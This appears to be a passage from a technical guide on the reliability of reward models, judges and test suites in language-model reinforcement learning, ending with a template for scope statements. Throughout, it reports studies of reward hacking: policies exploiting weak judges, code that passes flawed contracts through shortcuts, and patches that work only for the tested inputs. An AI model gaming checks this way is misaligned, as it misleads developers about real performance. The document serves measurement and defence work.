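The most detailed comparison comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics but had no effect on training.

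Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. The error figures given earlier for the weak judge are shares of all verdicts, not false positive and false negative rates, because they add up to 100% with its agreement rate (in medicine, 10.3% + 6.8% + 82.9%).

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 held-out prompts. They listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected, giving more weight to criteria worth more points.

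| Run | Wrong share of new credits, first check | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15% to 21% throughout | No upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28% throughout | No upward trend |

The 65% is a share of the new credits, not of all credited criteria. It is also a conservative figure, because a criterion that only two panel members rejected doesn't count as wrong. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise with the weak medical judge.

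The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, the answer covered a related topic but not the specific point.

Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, confirmed that the weak medical judge's rewards eventually stopped helping. The policy trained with that judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. The score the weak judge gave its own policy peaked at or near the end of training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

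Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a cheaper warning sign that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write answers, and calculate how probable those answers would be with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

The logarithms are averages per token. The gap starts below zero and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric as it would when shown it. In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. This is compatible with the earlier proof that the training record alone can't reveal accepted errors, because the gap also uses the rubric's text. But the gap can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

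That omission mattered even with the strong judge. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

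The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% went to checking for correctness or the absence of faults. Answers in the strong medical run became 2.8 times as long. The evidence is correlational, though. Each setup had only one training run, and nobody has yet repeated the training with rebalanced rubrics. The comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral either, because its judges were told to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims.

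HealthBench showed a clear improvement for the same strong-judge run. Doctors wrote its criteria independently of the training rubrics, but about three-quarters of its weight is on criteria that, like those rubrics, reward the presence of something in the response. An outside benchmark can therefore miss the same things as the reward, so an evaluator needs to check what kind of criteria it uses as well as who wrote them.

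### Keeping the reward out of the reported result

If the training reward is also the reported result, the score could rise because the model improved or because it learned to exploit the instrument. Testing on new prompts doesn't tell these apart if the same instrument scores the responses.

In one run of a small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct trained on 100 GSM8K problems. It earned a reward only when it gave a correct answer inside special tags.

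| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer inside the tags (the reward) | 10.0% | 27.0% |
| Tags used | 41.7% | 89.0% |
| Last number in the text is correct | 26.5% | 28.2% |

Someone who reported only the reward would conclude that accuracy had almost tripled. Most of the gain seems to come from using the tags.

In another run, the model was rewarded when the last number in its response was correct. This rule had identified the model's final answers more reliably than the other two extraction rules tested. Measured by this rule, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5%, but when a separate judge scored the model's most likely answers to 50 problems, the number correct fell from 23 to 16. The change in how the model generated its answers may explain part of this reversal. Each setup was run only once, so this is weak evidence about which rule trains best.

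Tan (2026) describes a larger case in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 tasks in Dafny. In this programming language, a contract states what a program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of the run.

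Tan then examined the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks. One contract required only a non-negative result, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another task already contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. Dafny's verdicts were correct, and an automatic check had confirmed that the model left the contracts unchanged. The fault was a specification error, and the held-out tasks came from the same flawed collection as the training tasks.

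Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts. The thesis's abstract also reports a peak reward of 58.1%, which readers could mistake for a pass rate. Programs that only compiled earned partial credit, so the share that passed verification at the peak must have been between 53% and 58%.

Tan then had a language model rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept 1,149. In a new run on these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filter had also removed easy tasks, so the difference from 0.581 doesn't measure how much the first model had cheated. To measure that, an evaluator would have to test the original and trained models on the same tasks, using sound contracts that weren't used to compute the reward.

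### Reward models and specialised metrics

Researchers in translation and summarisation have long used automatic metrics to evaluate text. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that these metrics and reward models serve much the same purpose, but that the two groups of developers rarely cite each other. Metrics usually measure one quality of one kind of text, while a reward model has to score many kinds of answers.

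Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters, on a difficult set of translation pairs. The task was to identify which of two translations people had rated higher. The table gives the percentage correct.

| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
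| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi was clearly the best in one translation direction, nearly tied for first in another, and the worst in the two directions into English. It is therefore a useful baseline that takes little compute, but the results don't support using it for every direction.

In a second test, models judged whether a source article supported a summary. A model trained specifically for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with at most 0.50 for general language models. Two of the general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, but this agreement doesn't show that either model was right.

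Researchers who study metrics also distinguish between ranking individual outputs and ranking systems. A judge with large random errors on single answers can still rank two models correctly, because the errors average out over thousands of answers. Another judge might order each model's answers well but add a point for one model's house style, which would make its comparison of the two models wrong. Selection depends on ranking individual outputs well and published comparisons depend on ranking systems well, so an evaluator needs to test both.

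Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods but keep their instruments separate, because a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. If a developer uses the best available metric as a reward, someone has to find a different metric for the published result.

| Use | Required test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Run best-of-N with the intended policy, prompts and N, and have an oracle label the chosen answers. | The top score keeps rising with N, but the chosen answers stop improving. |
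| Training, before the full run | Measure errors and score variance on the policy's own answers, try empty and garbled outputs, and do a pilot run. | Most answers to a prompt get nearly the same score, or an empty answer passes. |
| Training, during the run | At regular intervals, have an oracle check newly credited answers or criteria, and compare new answers with the original model's without using the rubric. | Reward rises while the oracle's score stalls, or answers keep getting longer. |
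| Evaluating one model | Use an instrument that played no part in training and has different kinds of criteria, with the same generation settings before and after. | The gain shrinks or reverses under another extraction rule or judge. |
| Comparing models | Check the instrument's ranking of whole models against an oracle's, with labels from each model. | The instrument's error rates differ between the models. |

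## Writing the scope statement

A scope statement is a short document that lists an instrument's target property, criterion, loci, time horizons and error rates, along with the uses these support. Existing documentation formats cover parts of this, and some of their questions are worth reusing.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, proposed a format for documenting reinforcement learning systems. They argued that the main risks of such systems come from how designers specify the task, so designers should record their choices before deployment. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a template with six parts:

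- System details: who runs the system, when the reward applies and whom to contact.
- Optimization intent: the goal, the metrics and any known failures.
- Institutional interface: the people the system affects and how they can contest its decisions.
- Implementation: the reward, the environment, the measurements, the algorithm and the data.
- Evaluation: the tests before deployment and how far their results carry over to real use.
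- System maintenance: when to revisit the report, and a log of changes.

Several entries suit a scope statement well. Designers give the planning horizon under the goal. Under "oversight metrics", they list relevant metrics left out of the reward, with their reasons for excluding and monitoring them. In the environment entry, they state which dynamics the optimisation takes into account and which remain external. In the measurement entry, they state when the measurements are valid and how they are likely to be biased.

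Gilbert and colleagues completed the template for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. The entry on the validity of the evaluation is very good. Users gave a thumbs-up to only about 4% of the largest version's messages and flagged about 1% as off-topic. If people react only to exceptional messages, the chatbot could be much worse than its ratings suggest. Paid testers' ratings had other limits, since the testers had conversations of only 15 messages and called fewer messages rude than ordinary users did.

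The entries closest to a scope statement are much weaker. The goal entry lists three possible goals but no planning horizon. The environment entry mentions personal computers and the lack of a programming interface, but no external dynamics. The measurement entry is blank. The share of messages on unsafe topics is listed as an oversight metric, but the reward entry describes a reward based on minimising safety risk, so a reader can't tell whether the reward already includes that metric. These gaps may be partly due to the template, which puts three or four questions into one entry and so makes it easy to answer one and overlook the rest.

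Another of their examples, a hypothetical system that smooths motorway traffic, has a proper horizon entry. Each simulated run lasts 3,600 seconds and covers 800 metres of road, and the entry explains why typical driving patterns can emerge at that scale. But it mistakenly gives 1,800 steps per run, when steps of 0.2 seconds make 18,000. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reader who relied on the wrong number would calculate the last step's weight as about 0.17, when it is practically zero.

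The traffic reward depends on the speed of traffic as a whole and on the gaps in front of the autonomous vehicles. One of the oversight metrics is the longest time any vehicle spends in the area, which could be very long for one driver while the reward stays high. The example doesn't explain why this metric is not part of the reward. Stating the reason would help the next engineer, who might otherwise add the metric without knowing about any problem the designers had already found.

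A Reward Report describes a whole deployed system, which may contain several instruments. It has no separate entry for each instrument's false positive and false negative rates.

### A reporting protocol for verifiers

Error rates are central to the protocol that Gupta and Joshi recommend at the end of their survey. It has six groups of items:

- The verifier: its identity, version, extraction settings and coverage, how finely it judges, any limit on output length and, separately, the grader for the final evaluation. Answer extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.
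- Verifier errors: the false positive and false negative rates, or J and its interval, measured once when training begins and again when it finishes, using answers that the policy itself wrote. Researchers should also report the pattern of the errors, the results of attacks on model-based verifiers and the share of invalid responses.
- Training: an oracle's score beside the reward, the final and best versions of the policy, and the variation between runs. Results should include the share of problems solved in one attempt and in any of k attempts. Researchers shouldn't treat the variety of a policy's outputs (its entropy) as a sign that training is healthy.
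- Evaluation: more than one family of models, benchmarks newer than the model, a test for leaked questions, and results by problem and category. The protocol also includes comparison runs that reward answers at random or only for their format.
- Rewards without an answer key: the accuracy of the rewards as well as of the substitute answers. When one policy used its own majority answer as the key, only 37% of the keys were right at first but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority.
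- Data and release: checked reference answers, published verdicts and code, and a true-reward filter on any training examples that come from another model. In one experiment, only 1.2% of such examples contained reward hacking, yet two of six models trained on them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

The comparison with random rewards is needed because some of the improvement in training may not come from the verifier. In one result from the survey, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random run, a developer would have credited the verifier with all 29.1 points. The cause of the gain from random rewards is still disputed, but one possible explanation is that the test questions leaked into the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model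 could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

About half of the protocol's items describe a training experiment and belong in the report on that experiment. The items on the verifier and its errors can go into a scope statement unchanged. But the protocol has no entry for the target property, the omitted loci, the time horizon or the permitted uses. Gupta and Joshi list separating verifier errors from badly specified rubrics as an open problem, and a researcher could complete every item of their protocol without addressing it.

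### Model cards and evaluation formats

Model cards are short documents that accompany a trained model. The usual template, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, has an entry for out-of-scope uses as well as intended ones. The out-of-scope entry is valuable for a reward model because many users download one without knowing how its developers tested it. For example, the entry "Don't compare scores across prompts" would prevent a common mistake.

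In practice, model cards are often short. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) collected the cards of the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face. Of the 926 in English, only 231 contained at least 1,000 words of description. Length is a crude measure of quality, but a card much shorter than that is unlikely to explain how the model's scores were obtained.

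*Eval Factsheets* (2025) criticises model cards for reporting performance figures without a structured account of how the developers obtained them or the assumptions needed to interpret them. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that the model card template doesn't specify how to link each capability to a benchmark, prompt and metric. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal despite the similar name, combines a reporting format with data from the evaluation runs and information about the benchmark.

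NIST, the US government's standards institute, has also drafted guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later NIST draft for organisations that want to design their own assessments.

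*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), builds on AI 800-2. It tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, acknowledge any aspects they exclude, and check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. A designer who starts from the available tests will tend to describe a target that fits them, so it makes sense to write the target property before the criterion.

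Training environments need documentation too, since many developers now distribute them as software packages. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a language model, describes environments that users install as Python modules. Each has its own version and can combine several reward functions with adjustable weights, and the same package can be used for training and evaluation. These details identify the instrument precisely, and the code contains the exact criterion. But the code can't show what the designer wanted the score to reflect, or whether a package tested for evaluation is safe to train on.

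| Format | Subject | Entries worth borrowing | What a scope statement has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Reports | A deployed learning system | Planning horizon, metrics outside the reward, external dynamics, measurement validity | Target, criterion and error rates for each instrument |
| Gupta and Joshi's protocol | A training experiment | Version, settings, error rates at the start and end of training | Target property, loci, horizons, permitted uses |
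| Model cards | A trained model | Intended and out-of-scope uses | How the developers obtained the scores, and what affects them |
| *Eval Factsheets*, *EvalCards*, *Evaluation Cards* | An evaluation, or its results | Links between a claim, a benchmark and a method | Changes in the score's reliability when a policy trains on it |
| AI 800-2 and the international guidance | Automated evaluation | Definition of the construct, excluded aspects, comparison with human judgement | Separate entries for training and selection |

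### A short template

The template below has nine entries and should fit on two pages. The work described in the previous sections supplies the content for each entry.

1. Identity and version: one version number for the software, settings, prompts, answer extraction and reference answers together.
2. Target property: one sentence on what the score should reflect.
3. Criterion: one sentence on what the instrument checks. For a reward model, this includes whose choices it predicts and under what instructions.
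4. Loci: which ones can change the score directly or indirectly, which ones can't, and which ones the designer excluded on purpose, with a reason for each omission.
5. Horizons: the reward window, the moment of measurement and the validity period, on separate lines.
6. Error rates: counts and intervals, with the policy, the sample, the oracle and the date.
7. Permitted uses: a separate answer for training, selection and evaluation. If nobody has tested a use, the answer is no.
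8. Known failures: current ones, and repaired ones with the version that repaired them.
9. Events that void the statement: changes after which nobody should rely on it without a new check.

Repaired failures are useful to include in a scope statement because they help readers interpret scores. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides an example. It describes an environment, now at version 0.4.1, in which a model diagnoses faults in the training of other models and a fixed program awards partial credit. In an early version, information attached to the prompts revealed the answers, and a simple keyword rule got a perfect score of 1.000. After repairs, the same rule scored 0.296, while the model GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.676. A reader who knows this can compare the model's score with 0.296 instead of 0, and can distrust any results from the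 early version.

### A test suite for code repairs

All the names and numbers in this example are invented. The instrument runs a separate test suite for each of 600 repair tasks.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Identity and version | Repair Tests 2.3: 600 tasks from 40 Python projects. Python 3.11, four processor cores. |
| Target property | The patch fixes the fault in the task description and breaks nothing that worked before. |
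| Criterion | The patched project passes every test in the task's suite within 10 minutes. |
| Loci that affect the score | Directly: the behaviour of any code the tests run, and its running time if it exceeds the limit. Indirectly: the agent's reasoning and actions, through the patch. |
| Loci that don't | Readability, because we have no reliable automatic check. Code that no test runs, because wider tests would take too long. Outside systems and other people, because the agent has no network access. |
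| Excluded on purpose | The text of the reasoning, so that it stays useful for monitoring. Don't give it to any grader added later. |
| Reward window | Until the agent submits its patch, with no discount. |
| Moment of measurement | Once, after submission. |
| Validity period | The project version named in the task. A pass says nothing about later releases. |
| Error rates, start of training (March 2026) | Two reviewers each labelled the same 400 patches, one per task. The tests accepted 24 of 160 wrong patches (15%, interval 10% to 21%) and rejected 24 of 240 right ones (10%, interval 7% to 14%). |
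| Error rates, step 2,000 (April 2026) | Same method. The tests accepted 31 of 100 wrong patches (31%, interval 23% to 41%) and rejected 27 of 300 right ones (9%, interval 6% to 13%). |
| Permitted uses | Training: policy P only, up to step 2,000, with a review of accepted patches every 500 steps. Selection: no, not tested. Evaluation: not for any policy trained on these tests. |
| Known failures | Version 2.1 left the published fixes in some projects' histories; 2.2 removed them. Some accepted patches work only for the inputs in the tests: 5 of the 24 wrong ones in March and 19 of the 31 in April. |
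| Events that void it | A change to the tests, time limit or Python version; a different policy; training beyond step 2,000; any confirmed case of a patch that alters the tests. |

In the March audit, the tests passed 60% of the patches, and 60% of the patches were correct. In April, the tests passed 76%, and 75% were correct. These averages were close because the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out, so comparing only the averages would make the tests look almost perfect.

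The false positive rate doubled between the audits. Over the same period, patches that work only for the tested inputs rose from about a fifth of the wrongly accepted patches to over three-fifths. This suggests a worse cause than the policy having stopped making obvious mistakes, which could raise the rate harmlessly by leaving only mistakes that are harder to detect. The statement therefore sets a limit on further training.

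### A general preference model

A reward model needs some different entries, because it ranks answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. The names and numbers here are also invented.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Identity and version | Preference Model 1.4: 8 billion parameters, 120,000 training pairs, scoring prompt C, answers of up to 4,000 tokens. |
| Target property | The answer helps the user without causing harm, and where the two conflict, avoiding harm comes first. |
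| Criterion | Contract labellers with the March 2026 guidelines and about five minutes per pair would choose this answer over another answer to the same prompt. |
| Loci that affect the score | Every word of the prompt and answer, including the answer's length, tone and formatting. |
| Loci that don't | The content of any web page the answer cites, because neither the model nor the labellers could open it. What the user does next, and any effect on other people, because nobody followed up. |
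| Excluded on purpose | The policy's chain of thought, so that it stays useful for monitoring. An automatic check on every input enforces this. |
| Reward window | One score per answer, with no discount. |
| Moment of measurement | Immediately after the policy finishes its answer. Labellers also judged immediately after reading. |
| Validity period | Until the guidelines change. Answers about prices, laws or software may go out of date sooner. |
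| Error rates (June 2026) | On 1,000 new pairs of answers from policy Q, the model disagreed with the labellers on 220 (22%, interval 19% to 25%). Experts with web access checked 300 of these pairs, and the model disagreed with them on 93 (31%, interval 26% to 36%). The labellers disagreed with the experts on 60 (20%). |
| Permitted uses | Selection: the best of up to 16 answers from policy Q, after an expert check of 200 selected answers. Training: policy Q for up to 500 steps, the length of the pilot run, with expert checks every 100. Evaluation: no. Don't compare scores across prompts or set a fixed pass mark. |
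| Known failures | The model favours length. It ranked the pair wrongly in 58 of the 120 cases where experts preferred the shorter answer, and in 35 of the 180 where they preferred the longer one. |
| Events that void it | A new policy, scoring prompt or set of guidelines; training beyond step 500; a rise of more than 20% in the average length of answers. |

The three error figures help a developer decide what to fix. A reward model that predicted the labellers' choices perfectly would still disagree with the experts on 20% of the pairs. To get below that, the developer would have to change the labels, for example by giving the labellers web access or more time.

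The preference for length also explains one of the voiding events. If training makes the answers longer, the policy produces more of the answers that the reward model scores too highly, and the error rates from June no longer apply.

### Vague and usable entries

Claims about an AI system's capabilities often don't match what the benchmark actually measured, as NIST notes in a list of open problems in AI measurement. Vague documentation makes the mismatch hard to notice. Suppose the criterion for the repair tests read "measures code quality", and a reader had to predict the score of three patches:

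- The first fixes the fault, but nobody can follow the code.
- The second is clear and well organised, but fails on an input that the tests don't include.
- The third fixes the fault in the cleanest possible way, but takes 11 minutes to run.

The first two pass and the third fails. A reader who saw only "measures code quality" would probably expect the first two to lose marks and the third to do well. Someone who read the criterion in the example statement would predict all three results correctly.

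A simple way to test any entry is to give it to a colleague who has never used the instrument, along with a few cases, and ask what score each case would get. If the colleague can't tell, or is confident and wrong, the entry needs rewriting. The same test works for other common phrases.

| Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|
| Measures code quality | Passes if the patched project passes the task's tests within 10 minutes. Readability doesn't affect the score. |
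| 88% accurate | In March, accepted 24 of 160 wrong patches and rejected 24 of 240 right ones. |
| Resistant to reward hacking | After 2,000 steps of training, 19 of 31 wrongly accepted patches worked only for the tested inputs. |
| Not for high-stakes use | Not for published results about a policy trained on these tests. |

The tests judged 352 of 400 patches correctly in the March audit, so "88% accurate" is a correct summary. The same summary would fit a test suite that accepted 48 of the 160 wrong patches and rejected none of the right ones, but that suite would be a much worse choice for training than the audited one.

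### Does the list of omissions ever end?

The scope statement for a test suite can list what affects the score, then cover the rest in one sentence: "Anything not listed here doesn't affect the score." The list is finite because an engineer can trace exactly what the scoring program receives. This largely answers the objection that nobody could finish listing what a score leaves out, since a score ignores almost everything in the world.

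The statement still needs to name the omissions that are likely to cause trouble. Three questions help identify them. Does the omitted property matter to the target or to anyone the work affects? Could the policy raise its score by sacrificing that property? Would a reasonable user assume the score covers it? The statement should name the readability of a patch, for which all three answers are yes, but it can leave out the colour scheme of the project's website, for which all three are no.

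This answer works less well for a learned reward model. Every word of the text can affect the score, so a list of loci is little help in identifying which features matter, and there are too many features to test them all. The questions also don't help find a property that nobody has thought of. Gilbert and colleagues accept that designers can't set out every possible specification in advance, which is one reason they want Reward Reports to be revised after deployment.

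A statement should therefore not claim to be complete. It can include a line on how the list was made, such as "two engineers and a project maintainer spent three hours on this in March 2026", so that readers can judge how much effort went into it. A list that only the instrument's developer worked on deserves less trust.

*Evaluation Cards* treats a card as useful even if evaluators don't fill in every field, which is sensible because a partial statement is better than none. But a blank field is ambiguous. The blank measurement entry for BlenderBot 3 could mean that nobody knew the answer, that nobody looked for it or that somebody forgot to enter it. An evaluator who hasn't looked can write "not checked", so that the next user knows where to start.

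### Is it worth the cost?

Another objection is that this work costs more than it returns. Toma and colleagues note that documentation is slow and demanding to write and that developers often give it low priority. For a scope statement, though, most of the cost is in the audits. In the repair example, two reviewers each labelled all 800 patches. At 15 minutes per patch, that takes 400 hours in total, or $30,000 at $75 an hour. For a $400,000 training run, the audits pay for themselves if they reduce the chance of wasting the run by at least 7.5 percentage points. For a $20,000 run, they could never pay for themselves this way, and a much smaller audit would make more sense.

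Smaller audits can be good enough because greater precision requires many more outputs. With 100 wrong outputs, an estimated false positive rate of 15% has a margin of about 7 points either way, and halving that margin takes 400 wrong outputs. A developer who only needs to know whether the rate is closer to 5% or 30% can stop at 100. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises balancing the number of test items against the budget.

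There is some evidence that finding faults is worthwhile. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another study, stricter graders for tool-using agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success at their tasks. But the leaky MBPP tests described earlier hardly affected performance on new problems, so fixing them might not have produced a better model. These results also don't show that writing a scope statement leads anyone to make repairs.

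Language models can write some of the scope statement. Toma and colleagues built a tool that drafts model cards from a project's files and papers. Of 48 cards, 54% were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The drafts differed most from the human versions in sections that require interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations. A model could draft the identity entry from the configuration files, but the designer should write the target property, since the files may not show what the designer wanted.

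Sharing a scope statement also saves work. When many teams install the same training environment, they can all take the criterion, the loci and the known failures from one statement. They can't simply reuse the error rates, which apply to the audited policy, but knowing where the instrument tends to fail lets them check their own policies with smaller samples.

A quick experiment that nobody will publish or build on doesn't need the full template. The developer can record the version number, target property and criterion in three lines at the top of the code, and add the other entries if someone else wants to use the instrument.

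## Keeping the statement current and checking one written by others

A scope statement that was accurate when signed can be wrong a month later. The policy may start making different mistakes, or the company hosting the judge may replace the underlying model. Someone may edit a task without updating its tests, or give the agent tools it didn't have during the audit.

### Stronger policies make mistakes that are harder to catch

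The best measurement of the first problem is in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, as mentioned earlier. If the judge accepted 95% of the right solutions from both models, Youden's J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

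The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, which makes it less likely that the strong model's errors came from harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. The strong model was more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looked sound.

GPT-4o's advantage as a judge over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the models writing the solutions became stronger. When strong models wrote the solutions, filtering with either judge raised the share of right answers by at most about 10 percentage points.

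These results come from comparing different models, so they don't show how error rates change as one policy trains. The judge and the stronger model in the example are also both from the Qwen family and may share some blind spots, although Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern for nearly all judges. Gupta and Joshi treat the effect as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer, but they cite one clear case from training, in which the answer key was the policy's own majority vote. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

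The average error rate can also stay the same while the kind of error changes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of acceptance as a property of each wrong output. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. If every wrong answer has an independent 30% chance of passing each reading, only 2.7% will pass three readings. If the judge always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers, all of those will pass all three. An auditor can tell these cases apart only by testing the judge on the policy's own mistakes, preferably several times each.

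### What changes when the judge does

A developer who calls a hosted judge by a general name, without a dated version, may get a new model without changing any code. The new judge may be better for one use and worse for another. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team compared two judges with human opinions of web pages that eight models had built. The rank correlations imply that Qwen3.7-Plus put 24 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the same order as people did, and that Qwen3.6-Max did so for 25. But on 15,698 individual comparisons of pages, Qwen3.7-Plus agreed with people 6,339 times and Qwen3.6-Max 5,368 times. A developer who switched to Qwen3.6-Max because it ranked models slightly better would get a judge that is worse at picking the better of two pages.

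The team also found that a stricter prompt lowered the scores without changing the order of the models. After such an edit, a published ranking would still hold, but more work would fall below a fixed pass mark.

### When the task and its checker drift apart

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) uses the term "artifact drift" for disagreement between the four parts of an agent task: the instruction, the environment, the reference solution (or oracle) and the verifier. When people create these parts separately, each may describe a slightly different task. For example, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, because the verifier accepted empty responses. *Anchor* is mainly about building tasks, but later editing only one part causes the same problem.

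Their remedy is to generate all four parts from one specification. An expert describes a business process, such as ordering stock to fill customers' orders, and an engineer writes it as a set of constraints with a cost to minimise. A solver then finds the lowest possible cost, or rejects the task as impossible. A program uses the result to write the instruction, set up the business software, produce a reference solution and build the verifier. If someone changes a delivery deadline in the specification, the deadline changes in all four parts.

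The verifier accepts any solution whose final records satisfy the constraints and match the lowest cost, so if two suppliers offer the same price and delivery time, the agent can order from either.

Rana and Ivanov used this method to build 300 tasks in Odoo, a business management system. Experts spent about 40 hours on interviews and reviews, which produced 29 reusable patterns. Four checks followed:

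- An agent that does nothing should score zero. It did on all 300 tasks.
- The reference solution should get full marks. It did on all 300 tasks.
- A language model reads all the parts and reports contradictions.
- Any result that satisfies the constraints and beats the supposed optimum triggers a review, because either the specification or the verifier must be wrong.

The perfect results on the first two checks show only that the parts agree with one another. If the expert misremembered a rule about deliveries, all four parts would contain the same mistake and both checks would still pass, so someone else who knows the business has to review the specification. The method also works only for tasks with explicit rules and a measurable best result, which excludes most writing and much of software design.

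Teams that can't rebuild their tasks this way can still give the four parts a single version number and rerun the first two checks after every edit. They should also rescore old results after a repair. Rana and Ivanov cite work in which stronger tests affected leaderboard rankings in 40.9% of cases for SWE-bench Lite and 24.4% for SWE-bench Verified.

Longer tasks can make a statement out of date too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that employees tried on long-running work. It failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

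### Does every fixed reward stop working?

The Qwen team makes the much broader claim that no fixed reward function can remain effective as a policy becomes more capable, and that verification has to develop along with the policy.

The team's best evidence comes from its training run without a behaviour monitor. Late in the run, the share of passes free of suspicious behaviour fell sharply, although the overall pass rate could stay high or even rise. The same tests had become a worse guide to legitimate work. This decline didn't happen with the monitor, whose list of shortcuts the team kept updating.

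This supports using a monitor, but isolating the benefit of updating it would also require a run in which the monitor kept its original list. All the evidence comes from the company's internal models. As further support, the team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do. That limits every verifier from the start, so it doesn't explain why one would get worse over time.

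Another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey gives some support for repeated updates. Researchers fine-tuned judges to reject phrases that had fooled them, and the average number of false positives in training fell from 655 to 42. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

But some fixed instruments do not become less accurate during training. With the strong medical judge described earlier, the share of wrongly credited criteria did not trend upward, and the leaky MBPP tests did not accept more wrong programs over 800 steps. An exact checker for a narrow task has no false positives for a policy to exploit. The claim is therefore most convincing for instruments that stand in for a broad target, such as "good engineering", and too strong as a rule for all rewards.

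A fixed reward can also stop being useful for training while its verdicts remain as reliable as before. Once every answer passes, training has no signal left and the developer needs harder tasks.

### When to audit again

The table lists events that should trigger a new check. The last row sets a six-month interval because some changes leave no obvious sign. The interval is arbitrary, but according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least that often whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating.

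| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
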